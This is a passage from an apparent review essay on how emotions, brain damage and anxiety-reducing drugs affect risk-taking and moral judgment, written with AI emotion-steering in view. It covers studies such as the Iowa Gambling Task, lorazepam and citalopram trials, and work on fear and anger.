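Bechara and colleagues compared seven patients with ventromedial damage to 44 healthy people and nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. The healthy players and the patients with damage elsewhere tried all the decks, favoured A and B early on, and then moved to C and D. The ventromedial patients kept going back to A and B. One of them, E.V.R., played the game four times over about seven months without improving, while healthy players got better with practice.

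After a large penalty, the patients avoided that deck for a while, as healthy players did, but then returned to it too soon. In another version of the task, where penalties came at once and rewards came later, the penalties influenced the patients more than the rewards did. Bechara and colleagues therefore described the problem as "myopia" for the future. On this reading, the patients still reacted to bad outcomes but could no longer respond emotionally to the prospect of them.

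In a second experiment, the same laboratory looked for the markers themselves by recording skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, also interrupted the game at intervals to ask players what they knew. Healthy players began to sweat more in the seconds before they took a card from a bad deck. According to the researchers, the sweating and the move towards the good decks both began before the players could say that anything was wrong with A and B. By about card 50, the players had a hunch. The Seattle Times' *Study* (1997) reported that seven of the ten healthy players could explain the winning strategy by card 80, and that the other three chose well anyway.

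Like everyone else, the patients sweated after wins and losses, but they did not sweat beforehand. Several of them worked out which decks were bad and still chose them. This finding bears most directly on whether knowledge can replace a missing emotional signal. S.M. similarly called snakes dangerous and then asked to touch one. *Sweating the small stuff*, a meta-analysis of skin conductance in the task, notes that patients with amygdala damage also play badly and fail to develop the anticipatory response.

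### What the players knew

The claim that healthy people choose well before they know why depends on how carefully experimenters ask what they know. The Iowa group had asked players two open questions, what was going on in the game and how they felt about it. People often leave out things they know when answering open questions, especially if they are still unsure. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, gave 20 students a detailed questionnaire instead. The students rated each deck, estimated its average result, its penalties and how often they came, and named the deck they would pick if they could use only one from then on. Another 20 students answered the original questions.

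Maia and McClelland got the same results as before when they asked the original questions. When they asked the detailed ones, nearly every student who was choosing well could also say which decks were better and give figures that justified the choice. The students reported the good strategy more reliably than they followed it. Maia and McClelland concluded that unconscious markers are not needed to explain how healthy people play, although they did not rule them out.

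Players may sweat because they know a deck is risky, and the sweating may play no part in their choice. Maia and McClelland also cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues, who changed the decks so that the good ones had the more variable payoffs. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, but still chose them more often. The Iowa researchers answered that sweating might reflect a positive marker in that version and a negative one in the original. That is possible, but then some signal besides sweating must guide whether a player takes a card or avoids it.

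Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that the hypothesis never depended on players being unaware. Its central claim is that emotional signals help people act on what they know, whether or not they are conscious of it. They asked why the patients who understood the game and still lost did not sweat, if sweating comes from knowledge. Maia and McClelland (2005) responded that at least 80% of their students knew by card 50 that the $50 decks were better, and that the Iowa data showed no statistically significant difference in sweating before that point. They added that the patients' brain damage could have cut the path from knowledge to sweating and, separately, the path from knowledge to action.

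The critics have the stronger argument about healthy players. But all of those players had working emotions, so their results can't show whether knowledge would be enough for good decisions without emotion. Only the patients' results can show that, and both sides accept that some patients knew the right choice and did not make it.

### The order of the cards

Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, suspected that the patients struggled because the start of the game is misleading. In the standard version, players are first drawn to the high-paying decks and then have to give them up. This is a form of reversal learning, in which an action that used to be rewarded no longer is. Rolls and colleagues used a simple test of reversal learning in which people earned points by touching one pattern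 on a screen and leaving another alone, until the rule switched. Patients with damage to the lower frontal lobes could report that the rule had changed but did not adapt their behaviour.

Fellows and Farah changed only the order of the cards, so that the bad decks no longer looked better at the start. The ventromedial patients then played about as well as healthy people. Patients with dorsolateral damage, which is higher up and towards the side of the frontal lobe, also did badly on the standard game, but difficulty reversing an early preference did not explain their scores. So a low score does not necessarily mean that a player lacks emotional signals.

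The shuffled game is the strongest evidence against the broad version of the hypothesis. If patients had no signal to mark a deck as bad, they should have failed whatever the order of the cards. They seem to learn from losses that come early, but to fail when they must first stop choosing a deck that has paid out.

Bechara and colleagues replied that abandoning a habit requires a "stop" signal, and that this signal is a somatic marker. Maia and McClelland answered that the ventromedial cortex connects directly to the striatum, a region deeper in the brain that helps select actions. Damage to the connected part of the striatum, they added, also impairs reversal learning. Sending the signal through the body would be slower and noisier. They also noted that ventromedial injuries usually cover several of nearly a dozen areas, so the same injury could blunt emotion and impair reversal learning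 without one causing the other. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* likewise rejects the idea that bodily feedback plays an important role in decisions.

Emotion could still matter to decisions even if the bodily mechanism is wrong. Linquist and Bartol, in *Two Myths about Somatic Markers*, describe the hypothesis as one possible account of how emotion guides choice, and say that research on ventromedial patients suggests emotions play a key role in practical decisions. The card game supports the claim that some patients fail to respond when a rewarding option turns bad, even when they can see that it has, but not the broader claim that judgment is impossible without emotion. Such a failure would be serious in daily life, where a friend, a job or an investment can change in the same way, but nobody has shown that the missing emotion causes it.

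Healthy players also do worse than the early reports imply. Chiu and colleagues reanalyzed the data on Maia and McClelland's 40 students. On average, those who answered the original questions took only 58.6 of their 100 cards from the good decks, and those who answered the detailed questionnaire took 63.55. At the decks' average payoffs, the first group's choices would earn about $430, out of a possible $2,500. Intact emotions did not protect either group from deck B, which wins often but occasionally loses heavily. Both groups took far more cards from it than from deck A, the other bad deck.

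### When ignoring a loss pays

Players in the card game can learn about a deck from a loss, but losing a fair coin toss doesn't help predict the next one, and a person who becomes wary after losing will turn down good bets. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) tested this kind of bet with 15 patients who had damage to brain regions involved in emotion. Eight had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the ventromedial region, three to the amygdala, and four to areas that represent the body. All 15 had done badly on the Iowa Gambling Task.

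Each person started with $20 and made 20 decisions. In each round they could keep $1 or bet it on a coin toss. If they lost the toss, the dollar was gone, and if they won, they received $2.50. The expected values are

keep: $1.00

bet: ½ × $2.50 + ½ × $0 = $1.25

Someone who never bets finishes with $20, while someone who always bets finishes with $25 on average. Constant betting leaves a player with less than $20 only if they win seven or fewer tosses, which happens about 13% of the time. So betting in every round is better for anyone who wants to maximise their money and can tolerate that risk.

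| | Patients with damage to emotion regions | Healthy people | Patients with damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 15 | 19 | 7 |
| Rounds in which they bet | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| After losing a bet | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| After winning a bet | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average final amount | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

All three groups began by betting often. The healthy people and the patients with damage outside the emotion regions bet less often as the game went on, especially after a loss. The patients with damage to the emotion regions bet about as often after losing as after winning.

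Luck made the benefit look larger in the final amounts than it was. Each bet adds 25 cents on average, so a group that bets in 83.7% of the 20 rounds should expect to finish with $20 + 0.837 × 20 × $0.25, or about $24.19 per person. The same calculation gives $22.88 for the healthy people and $23.04 for the patients with damage elsewhere, who evidently had bad luck with the coin. The better decisions were therefore worth about $1.20 to $1.30 per person, and the rest of the difference was chance. The betting rates are sounder evidence of the benefit, and they differ greatly between the groups.

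The same willingness to bet would have lost money on a worse bet. If a winning toss paid only $1.50, betting would be worth 75 cents on average, less than the $1 kept by not betting. Had everyone bet as often as before, the patients with damage to emotion regions would have finished with about $15.80 on average and the healthy people with about $17.10. Shiv and colleagues offered no bad bets, so we don't know whether the patients would have kept betting. A test with only good bets rewards boldness, just as a safety test with only dangerous requests rewards refusal. It can show that the patients were less cautious, but not that they were better at telling good bets from bad ones. The two gamblers with amygdala damage showed no loss aversion but still responded to the average payoff, which suggests that people can be both bold and sensitive to the odds.

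Unlike the card game, the coin toss rewards risk, and its players know the odds. Shiv and colleagues suggest that the brain may handle known and unknown odds differently, with emotion disrupting choices when the odds are known and helping when they aren't. Their experiment can't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that people who take more risks do better when the risks are worth taking. A card game with stated odds, or an investment game whose odds players had to discover, would help decide between the two explanations.

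Shiv and colleagues retell a more dramatic case of the same benefit from Damasio's writings. A patient with ventromedial damage was driving on an icy road where other drivers had braked in panic and skidded. He remembered that braking was the wrong response, steered gently out of a slide and drove on. He already knew what to do, and fear would only have interfered. But this is one anecdote, and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) reported Shiv's warning that people with this kind of damage typically lose their jobs and their friends. Loewenstein similarly told Discover that the stock market compensates people for taking risks, but that risk-taking can be disastrous in other situations.

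### Harming one person to save several

The effect of prefrontal damage is harder to grade in moral choices than in choices about coin tosses or card decks, because moral choices often have no right answer that the experimenter can calculate. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave 50 written scenarios to six patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage, 12 patients with damage that spared emotion regions, and 12 healthy people. All six ventromedial patients had reduced bodily responses to emotional pictures, and a clinical neuropsychologist rated their empathy and embarrassment as moderately or severely impaired.

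The three groups gave similar answers to the scenarios with no moral content and to those in which the harm was indirect, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. They differed over direct, "personal" harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. The 21 scenarios of that kind fell into two sets:

- In eight of them, healthy people agreed almost unanimously. One asked about abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. The ventromedial patients rejected the action every time, just as the others did.
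- In the other 13, people in both comparison groups disagreed among themselves. One asked about smothering a baby to save a number of people. The ventromedial patients were more willing to endorse the harm in every one of these dilemmas.

Across the 13 dilemmas, the patients' odds of endorsing the action were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. If healthy people endorsed an action 20% of the time, the patients would endorse it about 54% of the time. With only six patients, the difference barely reached the usual level of statistical significance. A general habit of answering "yes" can't explain it, because the patients' other answers were normal.

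People without brain damage had rated the actions in both sets as about equally emotional. Yet losing much of their social emotion changed the patients' answers only where two considerations conflicted. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules, which they still knew. A rule against harming others is enough to decide the case of the unwanted baby, since no competing rule favours abandoning it. When that rule conflicts with one about saving the most lives, aversion to the act seems to help healthy people decide, and the patients had less of this aversion.

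A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effect on everyone's welfare, would say that the patients answered the 13 dilemmas better than healthy people did. Someone who believes it is wrong to kill an innocent person even to save several others would say that the patients answered worse, and that the aversion they lacked was a response to a real moral wrong. Signal detection can't settle this disagreement, because calculating d' requires knowing which cases call for a refusal, and that is what the two sides dispute. Healthy people's answers can't serve as the standard either, since healthy people disagreed with one another.

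Calling these answers "utilitarian" may imply a motive the patients did not have. A person could accept smothering the baby out of greater concern for the people it would save, or because the idea no longer repels them, and would answer yes either way. The second reason seems more likely given the patients' diminished empathy. Patients with ventromedial damage also turn down unfair offers of money unusually often, which Koenigs and colleagues attribute to poorly controlled anger, so the damage doesn't simply remove negative emotion. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, and IEET, a technology-ethics institute, reported the researchers' caution that the answers can't predict how people would act in real situations.

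## What happens when drugs dampen negative emotion?

A developer who turned down a model's fear would probably do so only partway, so drugs are a closer comparison than brain damage, which is permanent and usually severe. Researchers can choose the dose, give it to healthy adults, and test the same people on another day with a placebo. In a double-blind trial, neither the volunteers nor the staff know who has taken what, so expectations should not differ much between drug and placebo. A single dose also wears off within hours or days, which leaves the brain little time to reorganise.

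Drugs are also much less precise than surgery or a steering vector. They reach receptors throughout the brain, and a drug that calms people may also make them drowsy, forgetful or slow. Any of these effects could change their choices.

### Benzodiazepines and risky choices

Benzodiazepines, such as alprazolam (Xanax), diazepam (Valium) and lorazepam, relieve anxiety by strengthening the effect of GABA, a chemical that inhibits neurons. In *Acute effects of alprazolam on risky decision making in humans*, Lane, Tcheremissine and colleagues (2005) gave 16 adults a placebo and alprazolam doses of up to 2 mg on separate occasions. The participants chose repeatedly between a risky option and a safer one, and alprazolam made them choose the risky option more often.

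Reduced anxiety is only one possible reason for the riskier choices. *Acute marijuana effects on human risk taking* reports that cannabis with 3.58% THC, its main intoxicant, also made people choose the risky option more often on a similar task, and alcohol has had similar effects. Flunitrazepam, another benzodiazepine, increased risky choices too, but high doses changed how people learned or remembered outcomes and how consistently they chose. General intoxication may therefore explain much of the change.

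*Diazepam produces disinhibitory cognitive effects in male volunteers* reports that, in a trial with 75 volunteers, men who took diazepam made riskier choices on a gambling test. On two fast reaction-time tasks, they were also worse at discriminating between stimuli (a lower d') and readier to respond (a more lenient criterion). Drowsiness alone would more likely make people respond less, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. But the drug also impaired planning on a puzzle that has little to do with danger. Diazepam seems to have weakened both caution and judgment, but the experiment doesn't show that reduced anxiety caused either effect.

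### Lorazepam and direct harm

Perkins, Leonard and colleagues (2013), in *A Dose of Ruthlessness*, gave volunteers lorazepam and asked them about moral dilemmas like those that Koenigs and colleagues gave to patients with prefrontal damage. The higher the dose, the more willing people were to endorse harming someone directly, whether or not the harm would save more lives.

*Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm* (Martinez, Chou and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with a low dose of lorazepam (0.5 mg). Each volunteer took the drug on one day and a placebo on another, and answered the dilemmas about two hours later. The first experiment, with 41 people, described the dilemmas from the volunteer's own point of view. The second, with 31 others, described them neutrally and then asked whether the act was permissible "for you" and "for other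 people".

| Share of harmful acts endorsed | Placebo | Lorazepam | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| Direct harm | 33.6% | 40.3% | 0.007 |
| Indirect harm | 63.9% | 48.3% | 0.069 |
| **Second experiment, "for you"** | | | |
| All dilemmas | 39.9% | 48.1% | 0.031 |
| Indirect harm | 44.0% | 60.7% | 0.139 |
| Direct harm, avoidable death | 23.1% | 28.0% | 0.149 |
| Direct harm, unavoidable death | 52.4% | 55.7% | 0.557 |
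| **Second experiment, "for other people"** | | | |
| All dilemmas | 51.0% | 52.5% | 0.638 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug had no effect. In the first experiment, endorsement of direct harm rose by about seven percentage points, which supports the finding of Perkins and colleagues. A general tendency to say "yes" can't explain the rise, because endorsement of indirect harm fell, though not significantly.

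The second experiment suggests that lorazepam made people less restrained in their own actions without changing their standards for others. That would be a loss of caution with little change in moral judgment. But if the drug works by reducing people's dread of harming someone with their own hands, responses to the dilemmas about direct harm should have changed most. Instead, about two-thirds of the overall rise came from dilemmas about indirect harm, where responses had moved in the opposite direction in the first experiment. Neither experiment was preregistered, so the researchers had not publicly committed to an analysis in advance, and the main comparison in the second experiment only just reached statistical significance.

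A larger trial measured different things and found no significant effect. In *Acute lorazepam administration does not significantly affect moral attitudes or judgments* (Martinez, Wei and colleagues, 2025), 81 people took the same dose and watched short animations of one person hurting or helping another. They rated the harmful acts −5.06 on placebo and −5.15 on lorazepam, on a scale from −7 (very blameworthy) to 7 (very praiseworthy). Sensitivity to injustice and automatic associations with moral acts did not change significantly either. Participants were judging what others did, so these results are consistent with the earlier experiment, which found no change for "other people", but they don't test whether lorazepam changes what people would do themselves.

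The 2025 trial also reports that people with high scores on placebo tended to show larger drops on lorazepam. This is weak evidence of a drug effect, because people who score unusually high on one day tend to score closer to average on another, with or without a drug. On the test of automatic associations, scores on the two days correlated at only 0.135, so this shift toward the average would be large. Scores this unstable would produce the reported correlation of −0.74 between the placebo score and the change even without a drug effect.

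### Propranolol and the weight of losses

Propranolol blocks some of the receptors for adrenaline and noradrenaline, which slows the heart and reduces bodily arousal. It does this without sedating people, according to slides from the NIH, the US medical research agency, so it is a useful comparison with benzodiazepines. It may also affect gambling, because there is evidence that people whose bodies react more strongly to losses than to gains tend to be more loss averse (reviewed in Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge, 2018).

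Sokol-Hessner, Leventhal and colleagues (2015) gave 47 people 80 mg of propranolol on one day and a placebo on another, about a week apart (*Determinants of Propranolol's Selective Effect on Loss Aversion*). They used people's choices between gambles to estimate their loss aversion, their general attitude to risk and how consistently they chose. They reported that propranolol reduced only loss aversion, by an amount that depended on people's initial loss aversion and body mass index. This effect looks like a milder form of what De Martino and colleagues found in the two people with amygdala damage.

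On average, however, the drug had no detectable effect. *Do stress hormones influence choice?* (Sarmiento, Ríos-Flórez and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of drugs that act on the body's stress systems, gives p = 0.34 for the overall comparison and describes the dependence on dose as post hoc, meaning that it came from an analysis made after the main result. The reduction appeared in people with a low body mass index. A dependence on dose is plausible, since 80 mg is 1.6 mg per kilogram for someone who weighs 50 kg but 0.8 mg per kilogram for someone who weighs 100 kg. But a trial that varied the dose directly would be much better evidence than a comparison of lighter and heavier people, who differ in other ways.

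In an earlier trial covered by the review, volunteers in a group of 32 distinguished less between large and small possible losses when they were likely to lose after taking 80 mg of propranolol. This suggests that their judgment was impaired, since someone who simply cares less about every loss can still prefer losing $5 to losing $50. The amygdala patients did not have this problem.

If arousal makes people loss averse, raising it should make them more so. Sarmiento and colleagues found no sign of this in two trials of yohimbine, which increases the release of noradrenaline. In one, yohimbine combined with hydrocortisone, a form of the stress hormone cortisol, reduced loss aversion. The other trial used half the dose of each drug and found no such effect. According to the review, the evidence that propranolol reduces sensitivity to losses is tentative, which seems right. Veeva's *molecular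 basis of loss aversion* lists a planned trial of propranolol, a dopamine drug and a placebo in about 60 healthy people.

Propranolol and lorazepam both calm the body in some sense, but they have opposite effects on moral choices. In an experiment mentioned in the review, 40 mg of propranolol made people more likely to judge harmful actions unacceptable, but only when the harm was direct and personal. The dose slowed their hearts but did not change the mood they reported. Bodily arousal therefore does not seem to be what normally makes people reject such harm.

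### Acetaminophen and the balloon task

Acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, appears to blunt both pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Keaveney, Peters and Way (2020), in *Effects of acetaminophen on risk taking*, tested a 1,000 mg dose in three double-blind experiments with a total of 545 young adults. Participants pumped up a balloon on a screen and earned money for each pump, but lost that balloon's earnings if it burst. People who had taken acetaminophen pumped more. In one of the experiments they also rated risky situations as less risky, which might explain their choices. The sample is much larger than in most of these trials, and sedation is unlikely to explain the results because the dose was an ordinary one.

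More pumping is not necessarily worse judgment. If a balloon is equally likely to burst on any of 128 pumps, a player who plans to stop after n pumps can expect to keep

n × (1 − n/128)

pumps' worth of money. Stopping at 30 yields about 23 on average, stopping at 40 yields 27.5, and the best point is 64, which yields 32. A player who usually stops at 30 would therefore gain from being bolder, as the patients did in the investment game.

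The balloon task also doesn't reliably show which emotion has changed. Sarmiento and colleagues describe a trial with 80 people in which fludrocortisone, a drug that acts on some of the same receptors as cortisol, made people pump more and burst more balloons. In another trial, with 103 people, those given hydrocortisone also burst more balloons, although a trial of a related drug in only 11 men found no change. If a painkiller that blunts feelings and drugs that mimic part of the stress response can have the same effect, extra pumping alone can't show that people have become less afraid.

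### Citalopram and the price of a shock

Citalopram, a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI) prescribed for depression and anxiety, slows the removal of serotonin from the gaps between neurons. According to *Normal Human Variation*, a 2010 experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues found that people who took citalopram were less likely to endorse killing or harming someone directly to save a greater number of people. This result is evidence against the idea that relieving negative emotion always makes people more willing to do harm.

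Those dilemmas were hypothetical, but Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) used real money and electric shocks in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*. They gave 43 people 30 mg of citalopram and 46 a placebo, then asked each to make 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The shocks would go to the person choosing or to an anonymous stranger. At the end, the computer picked one choice and carried it out.

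Leaving loss aversion aside, the researchers modelled the value of switching from one option to the other as

value = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

where κ measures aversion to harm. At κ = 0, a person will accept any number of shocks for more money. With money in pounds, κ = 0.25 means that a person wants at least 0.25/0.75, or about 33p, for each extra shock, and κ = 0.375 raises the price to 60p.

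Citalopram raised the average price people put on a shock from 35p to 60p when they would receive it themselves and from 44p to 73p when a stranger would. Over the whole task, people on the drug chose about 30 fewer shocks for themselves and 35 fewer for others. Loss aversion and pain thresholds did not change significantly. Passivity cannot explain the result, because doing nothing selected the option with more shocks in half the trials, so someone who was drowsy or slow to press the key would have caused more harm in those trials. The effect was stronger in lighter people, who received more of the drug per kilogram, though body weight may also affect baseline serotonin levels.

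It is less clear that citalopram dampened negative emotion here. People who took it reported feeling somewhat more "feeble", "troubled" and "incompetent", but none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of feelings tested, and they did not account for the change in choices. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* suggests that serotonin helps people hold back when they expect something unpleasant. A single dose may therefore have made bad prospects influence behaviour more, even though the same drug relieves anxiety when taken for several weeks. If so, the result fits the worry that suppressing negative emotion weakens caution quite well, because caution increased when the brain responded more to possible harm.

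The effect does not extend to every kind of caution or every group of people. *Role of serotonin in modulation of decision-making in Parkinson's disease* reports that citalopram made patients more likely to choose a risky gain over a certain one. *The Effects of Citalopram and Thalamic Dopamine D2/3 Receptor Availability on Decision-Making* (Zorick, Okita and colleagues, 2022) found no effect on the balloon task in people with alcohol dependence, but with only 12 participants it could easily have missed one.

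### Several weeks on escitalopram

Most of the drug experiments test a single dose, but developers would want a lasting change in a model. *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* (Langley, Armand and colleagues, 2023) is a closer comparison because it tested repeated doses. For an average of 26 days, 32 healthy people took escitalopram, the active component of citalopram, and 34 took a placebo. For most of that time the dose was 20 mg a day, which doctors also use to treat depression.

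The drug reduced reinforcement sensitivity, the extent to which what people have learned from rewards and penalties controls their choices. In models of this kind, the probability of choosing option A over option B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

where β is the sensitivity. Suppose someone has learned that A is better by 0.2. With β = 10 they choose A 88% of the time, and with β = 7 only 80% of the time, although they have learned exactly the same thing. Langley and colleagues estimated that escitalopram lowered β by 2.77 in a task where the better option changed partway through, with a 90% interval from 0.40 to 5.29. A second learning task also showed a reduction.

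This resembles, in a much weaker form, the behavior of the card players with ventromedial damage who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. But the change applied to rewards as well as penalties, and the authors suggest it may explain why many patients on SSRIs say they feel emotionally "blunted". After correction for multiple tests, the groups did not differ significantly in attention, memory, moral judgment or gambling. With about 30 people in each group, the trial could have missed small effects, but it is evidence against a broad collapse of judgment.

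Studies disagree on whether the drug weakens learning from punishment in particular. The 2023 analysis found almost no difference in how fast people learned from punishment. In *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* (Langley, Murray and colleagues, 2025), largely the same volunteers did another task in a brain scanner, in which one of two pictures lost them money 70% of the time and the other 30%. This time, those on escitalopram learned less from punishment. The 2025 paper also cites a trial in which seven days on an SSRI increased learning from punishment and reduced learning from reward, and another in which two weeks improved both. Differences in task and timing may explain some of these conflicting results. On timing, Langley and colleagues cite a meta-analysis finding that serotonin levels drop in the first week of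 treatment and rise over the next two.

### Partial suppression without a single target

The drug trials give some evidence that partly calming people can change how readily they take risks or endorse harm. These changes are usually modest and vary with the dose, the person and the kind of decision. No participant behaved as S.M. did in the pet shop, but none of the tests gave them a comparable chance to. Turning down a model's fear slightly would therefore not necessarily weaken every form of caution at once.

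The trials can't show the effect of reducing one negative emotion alone, because no drug does that. Even fear and anxiety are hard to separate. The psychologist Jeffrey Gray proposed that they are distinct systems and that anti-anxiety drugs affect only anxiety, but Lippold and Perkins note that earlier work in people found that lorazepam affected both, depending on the dose and the person's personality. Escitalopram seems to blunt pleasure along with distress, and propranolol can slow the heart without changing how people say they feel. An emotion vector could in principle be more selective than any of these drugs, provided that subtracting it changes little else in the model.

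## Do fear, anger and sadness push decisions the same way?

Which emotion vector is turned down matters only if unpleasant emotions affect decisions differently. Early researchers mostly grouped emotions by valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant they are, and expected any unpleasant emotion to make people more pessimistic. In *Beyond Valence*, Lerner and Keltner (2000) instead proposed the appraisal-tendency account, which predicts that fear and anger have opposite effects.

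An appraisal is a quick evaluation of a situation, such as how certain it is and who controls it. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* describes fear and anger as both unpleasant and intense, but links fear to uncertainty and little personal control, and anger to certainty and a sense of control. According to Lerner and Keltner, an emotion inclines people to appraise later events the same way until the problem that caused it has gone. Someone frightened by a letter from the tax office may therefore see a job offer as full of unknowns, while someone furious with a neighbour over a broken fence may feel sure the same offer will work out.

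### Fearful pessimists and angry optimists

Lerner and Keltner tested the account in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). In one study, people chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. The first would save 200 for certain, and the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Both save 200 people on average. Most people take the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths. Fearful people tended to avoid the gamble in both versions, and angry people were more willing to take it in both.

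In another study, 601 people estimated how likely they were, compared with others, to experience events such as a heart attack or marriage to someone wealthy. Fearful people were pessimistic about their futures, while angry people were optimistic, much like happy people. The same pattern appeared when the researchers induced fear or anger instead of measuring how prone people were to each.

Some of the original results were statistically weak, with p-values of 0.055 and 0.08. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the three studies of people's usual emotions, this time with 780 Americans, and found mixed support for the original findings. The table gives the change in people's answers for each one-point rise on an emotion scale, with the other two emotions held constant.

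| | Anger | Fear | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for the gamble | +0.42 | −0.08 (not significant) | +0.14 |
| Optimism about all events | +0.22 | −0.21 | +0.34 |
| Optimism about good events | +0.68 | −0.19 | +0.41 |
| Optimism about avoiding bad events | −0.20 | −0.22 | +0.28 |

The last row matters most for caution, and its results contradict the account. Angrier people, like fearful people, expected more bad events. They were more willing to gamble and more hopeful about good fortune, but no more complacent about illness or accidents.

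Anger and fear also tend to occur in the same people (r = 0.54 in Lu and colleagues' data). When the researchers didn't hold the other emotions constant, angrier people were slightly more pessimistic overall (r = −0.15), because they were also more fearful and less happy. The researchers also tested hope, which is pleasant but, like fear, goes with uncertainty and little control. The account predicts that hope makes people pessimistic about ambiguous events, but hopeful people were more optimistic about them.

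These figures show why "negative affect" is a poor single target. Suppose the associations were causal, which a survey can't establish, and both anger and fear fell by half a point. Overall optimism would hardly change, because the two effects nearly cancel:

½ × (0.21 − 0.22) = −0.005

But optimism about avoiding bad events would rise by ½ × (0.20 + 0.22) = 0.21, making people less wary, and optimism about good events would fall by about 0.25. A test that reported only the overall score would miss both changes.

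### How much fear changes risk-taking

Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020), in *The influence of fear on risk taking*, combined 136 results from 68 samples totalling 9,544 people. On average, more fearful people took fewer risks or judged risks to be greater, with a correlation of 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the differences between people. Individual results ranged from −0.52, where fear went with more risk-taking, to 0.84. The average was higher in experiments with real rewards (0.31) than in those without (0.14), which suggests that hypothetical gambles understate the effect.

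Wake and colleagues found that experiments with larger differences in fear between groups did not have significantly larger differences in risk-taking (r = 0.11). This is weak evidence about what would happen if one person became gradually less afraid, because the experiments also differed in many other ways. But it gives developers no reason to assume that halving a model's fear would halve its caution.

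The meta-analysis also gives little support to the idea that anger has the opposite effect to fear. If it did, fearful people should differ more from angry people than from people in a neutral mood. Instead, the average effect was smaller when the comparison group was angry (0.13) than when it was neutral (0.25), although the difference was not statistically significant and only 15 results came from comparisons with anger. Some individual experiments are more consistent with the idea. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) describes one that used a gambling task with real stakes, in which people made to feel angry took more risks than people made to feel afraid. *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking* also reports the predicted pattern, but only when the options were described as gains.

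*Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026), a much larger experiment, found no significant effect of emotion on risk-taking. It recruited 7,000 people online, about 50 times the average sample in the meta-analysis. Film clips made them calm, happy, afraid and anxious, sad, or a mixture of sad, angry and disgusted. The clips had large effects on the intended emotions, but people's choices in a risk task with real payments did not differ significantly between the pleasant and unpleasant conditions, or between any emotion and no film. Because anger appeared only in a mixture, the experiment is a weaker test of anger than of fear or sadness. In *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, Masters (2025) did find effects of emotion on risk-taking, but only in men, and also doubts some claimed links between particular emotions and risk-taking.

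### Fear of the choice and fear from elsewhere

Fear caused by a frightening film is incidental emotion, because the film is unrelated to the choice, while fear of the gamble itself is integral emotion. Van Well, O'Doherty and van Winden (2019) point out in *Relief from incidental fear evokes exuberant risk taking* that incidental feelings should have no bearing on a decision. A person who ignores a film while choosing an investment loses no information about the investment, so the 7,000 people whose choices barely changed were arguably responding sensibly.

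Integral fear can carry information about the danger at hand, and S.M. lacked it in front of the snakes. It is hard to study because the obvious way to make people more afraid of a gamble is to make the gamble worse, and then their choices might change because of the worse odds and not the fear. Most experimenters therefore induce an unrelated fear, and Wake and colleagues restricted their meta-analysis to fear of that kind. As a result, the best-measured effects of fear in healthy people are those of unrelated fear, which is less useful to them than integral fear.

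Steering a model with a fear vector is like showing a person a frightening film before an unrelated task, because the added fear has nothing to do with the passage the model is reading. Ablation also removes the part of the signal that varies with the situation, such as the rise in the "afraid" reading as the Tylenol dose increased. The null result with film clips therefore offers little reassurance to a developer who plans to ablate fear.

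### Anger and the refusal of unfair offers

Anger might help a person or a model refuse to be exploited. Researchers often study this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. According to *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders*, people usually reject offers below about 30% of the sum. In a single round, a player who cares only about money should accept even $2 out of $10, because rejecting it means getting nothing.

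Rejecting low offers can earn a responder more money when the same two people play repeatedly, because proposers adjust their offers to what the responder has accepted. Suppose a responder who accepts any offer gets $1 in each of ten rounds, for a total of $10. Another responder rejects everything below $4, and the proposer takes three rounds to learn this. The second responder gets nothing in those rounds and $4 in each of the remaining seven, for a total of $28. If the two players will never meet again, rejecting a low offer only loses the responder money.

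It is unclear whether anger causes these rejections. Pillutla and Murnighan (1996), in *Unfairness, Anger, and Spite*, argued that people see a small offer as unfair, become angry and act out of spite, and their large experiment fit this explanation. Other researchers have separated anger from punishment with the impunity game, in which the proposer keeps their share even if the responder rejects the offer. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, responders reported more anger in this version but rejected far fewer offers. They generally frowned at unfair offers, but frowning did not predict rejection. The researchers concluded that people reject offers that break their code of behaviour if rejection has consequences for the proposer.

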